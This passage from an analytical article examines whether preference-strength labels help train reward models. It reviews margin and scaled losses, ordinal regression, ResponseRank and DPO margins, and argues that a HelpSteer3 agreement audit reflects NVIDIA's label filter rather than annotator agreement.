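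By 2025, Wang and colleagues considered RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, because top scores exceeded 95% and some tasks contained formatting clues to the right answer. They still trained the HelpSteer3 models with the scaled loss, citing the 2024 result.

Touvron and colleagues had found that the margin improved the accuracy of their helpfulness model, especially on clearly different responses, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed it because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Preference strength may partly substitute for more comparisons, in which case it should help most with small datasets such as HelpSteer2-Preference.

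### Newer ways of using strength

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises both losses for fixing the values of m by hand. It proposes ordinal regression instead, which learns thresholds that divide the possible values of Δ into one range per label. If the range for "slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5, that label pulls a gap of 4 back down. Annotators who choose the same side with different strengths now contradict each other, so agreement on strength matters most directly for this kind of training.

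The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, for a total of six settings. Their best version had the highest average in three of the six settings on RewardBench and in four on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark. Among the older methods, scaling beat the margin in five settings on RewardBench but in only two on RM-Bench.

These tables compare ways of using strength and omit the plain loss, which appears only in an analysis of errors on RewardBench. There, the plain model made 433 errors and the ordinal model made 282. The ordinal model's errors also had a much smaller average gap, 0.50 against 3.83. This is the most favourable result for strength, but it covers one base model and one dataset. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the main results, since 282 errors in 2,985 tasks is 9%, while the ordinal model's average score implies about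 16%. The smaller gap on errors may partly reflect smaller gaps overall, because the method penalises large thresholds.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the seven-point label. On 448 held-out pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one step 72.5% of the time. Always answering "tie" would score about 22% and 55% (author's own calculation from the published label shares), so the model learned something about preference strength. The older models, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Since always answering "tie" would do better, their low accuracy probably reflects how the thresholds were fitted more than what information their scores contain.

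The precise strength of a preference seems to matter less. When the researchers shifted some or all of the labels by one step, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. They call this essentially unchanged. By that standard, the 1.2 points from 2024 would also count as essentially no change.

*ResponseRank* provides a better test of whether strength is useful beyond direction. The researchers used MultiPref, which keeps conflicting labels, and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. They ranked each annotator's comparisons by stated strength and trained the model to give stronger preferences wider gaps. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, this model scored 0.6 points higher than the plain model, a difference well within chance (p = 0.414). Ranking comparisons instead by how many of the four annotators agreed added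 3.0 points and matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

The researchers attribute the weak result to noisy self-reports and to a shortage of comparisons with different strength labels to rank against each other. MultiPref also records only two strengths. The agreement signal had an advantage because it uses four people's labels for every pair. The experiment does not include a version of the plain model trained on the share of annotators who chose each response, which would have used the same extra information. It does include a control with random strengths, which beat the plain model on MultiPref's test set but not on RewardBench 2. Some of the gain from a strength-aware loss can therefore come from the form of the loss rather than from the strength labels. The 2024 table has no random-strength control.

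Results for language models are mixed. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared models trained on HelpSteer3 with and without margins based on preference strength, using a separate reward model to judge their responses to 800 prompts. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the version with margins won 50.6% of the time (95% interval 47.2% to 53.9%). With an 8-billion-parameter model, it won 54.8% (51.4% to 58.2%). SimPO, which corrects for response length and uses no strength labels, won 58.9% against the same opponent. Each result comes from a single training run.

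*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing annotators two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger, instead of asking them to rate strength on a scale. This would avoid one person's "much better" being another's "better". The experiments used scores and judgments from AI models, so they don't show whether people would answer more consistently. They did show a trade-off that matters for any use of strength: improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make the trained model's responses worse.

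### Does strength predict another annotator's choice?

If strength labels are informative, a strong preference from some annotators should make it more likely that another chooses the same response. The September 2026 paper on uncertainty-normalized margins includes an audit of HelpSteer3 that tests this. For each pair with at least three labels, the researchers withheld one annotator's label and kept the case only if the others agreed on direction. They averaged the others' strengths and checked whether the withheld label favored the same response. They fixed the three strength bands in advance and reported 7,165 withheld labels from a development set of 2,476 prompts.

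| Average strength of the other labels | Withheld labels | Same direction | Random labels after NVIDIA's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

The 95% interval for the difference between the top and bottom bands runs from 2.98 to 4.32 percentage points. The researchers conclude that strength labels are relevant, with several caveats. The rates apply only where the remaining annotators agree, so 100% does not mean universal agreement. The audit does not show that the steps between strengths are equal or that strength measures confidence accurately. It also leaves open whether a strong label reflects a large difference in quality or just low noise.

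The main problem is NVIDIA's filter, which none of these caveats covers. It removed every pair on which the retained annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their preferences were slight. If two labels are +2, for example, the third cannot be −1. An average above 1.5 requires at least one label of 2 or 3, so the filter guarantees 100% agreement in the upper two bands, whatever the annotators thought.

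The audit's counts confirm that it used the filtered labels. A unanimous pair with three labels contributes three cases, but a pair split two to one contributes only one, because withholding either majority label leaves two that conflict. The 2,467 eligible pairs produced 7,165 cases, so 2,349 pairs must have been unanimous and 118 split. If all 118 dissenting labels fall in the lowest band, agreement there is 1 − 118/3,236 = 96.35%, which matches the published figure (author's own calculation).

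The last column of the table shows the result the same audit would give if three annotators had picked labels at random and NVIDIA had then applied its filter. The few surviving split triples would make up 10% of the cases in the lowest band and none elsewhere (author's own calculation). Random labels would therefore produce a difference of 10 points, nearly three times the difference in the audit. The permutation test does not help, because it assumes that strengths could be exchanged between pairs, but the filter makes it impossible for a split pair to have a strong label.

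Meta's results are better evidence that preference strength carries information. On held-out safety comparisons, Touvron and colleagues' safety model matched the annotator's choice 94.3% of the time for "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better" or unsure. This pattern doesn't follow from any rule about how labels are spread. However, these figures measure how well a model trained with margins predicts an annotator's choices, and another person might disagree with the annotator more often than the model does.

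To settle the question with HelpSteer3, researchers would need all three to five labels for every pair, including the outlying labels and the pairs that NVIDIA dropped. They should also condition on one annotator's strength at a time, since many developers have only one label per pair. MultiPref already allows a version of this test with two levels of strength. So does HelpSteer2 if its excluded items are restored, although its strengths come from differences between ratings. For some MultiPref pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, so a strong label there doesn't guarantee agreement.

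The resulting agreement rates could also replace values that developers now choose by intuition. In a method called soft labels, the developer trains the model to predict a set probability for each preference strength, and Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example of arbitrary values. If other annotators agreed with 90% of "much better" labels and 60% of "slightly better" ones, a Bradley-Terry model should learn reward gaps of about 2.2 and 0.4 between the two responses. If the two rates were nearly equal, the strength labels would add little information beyond which response was preferred.
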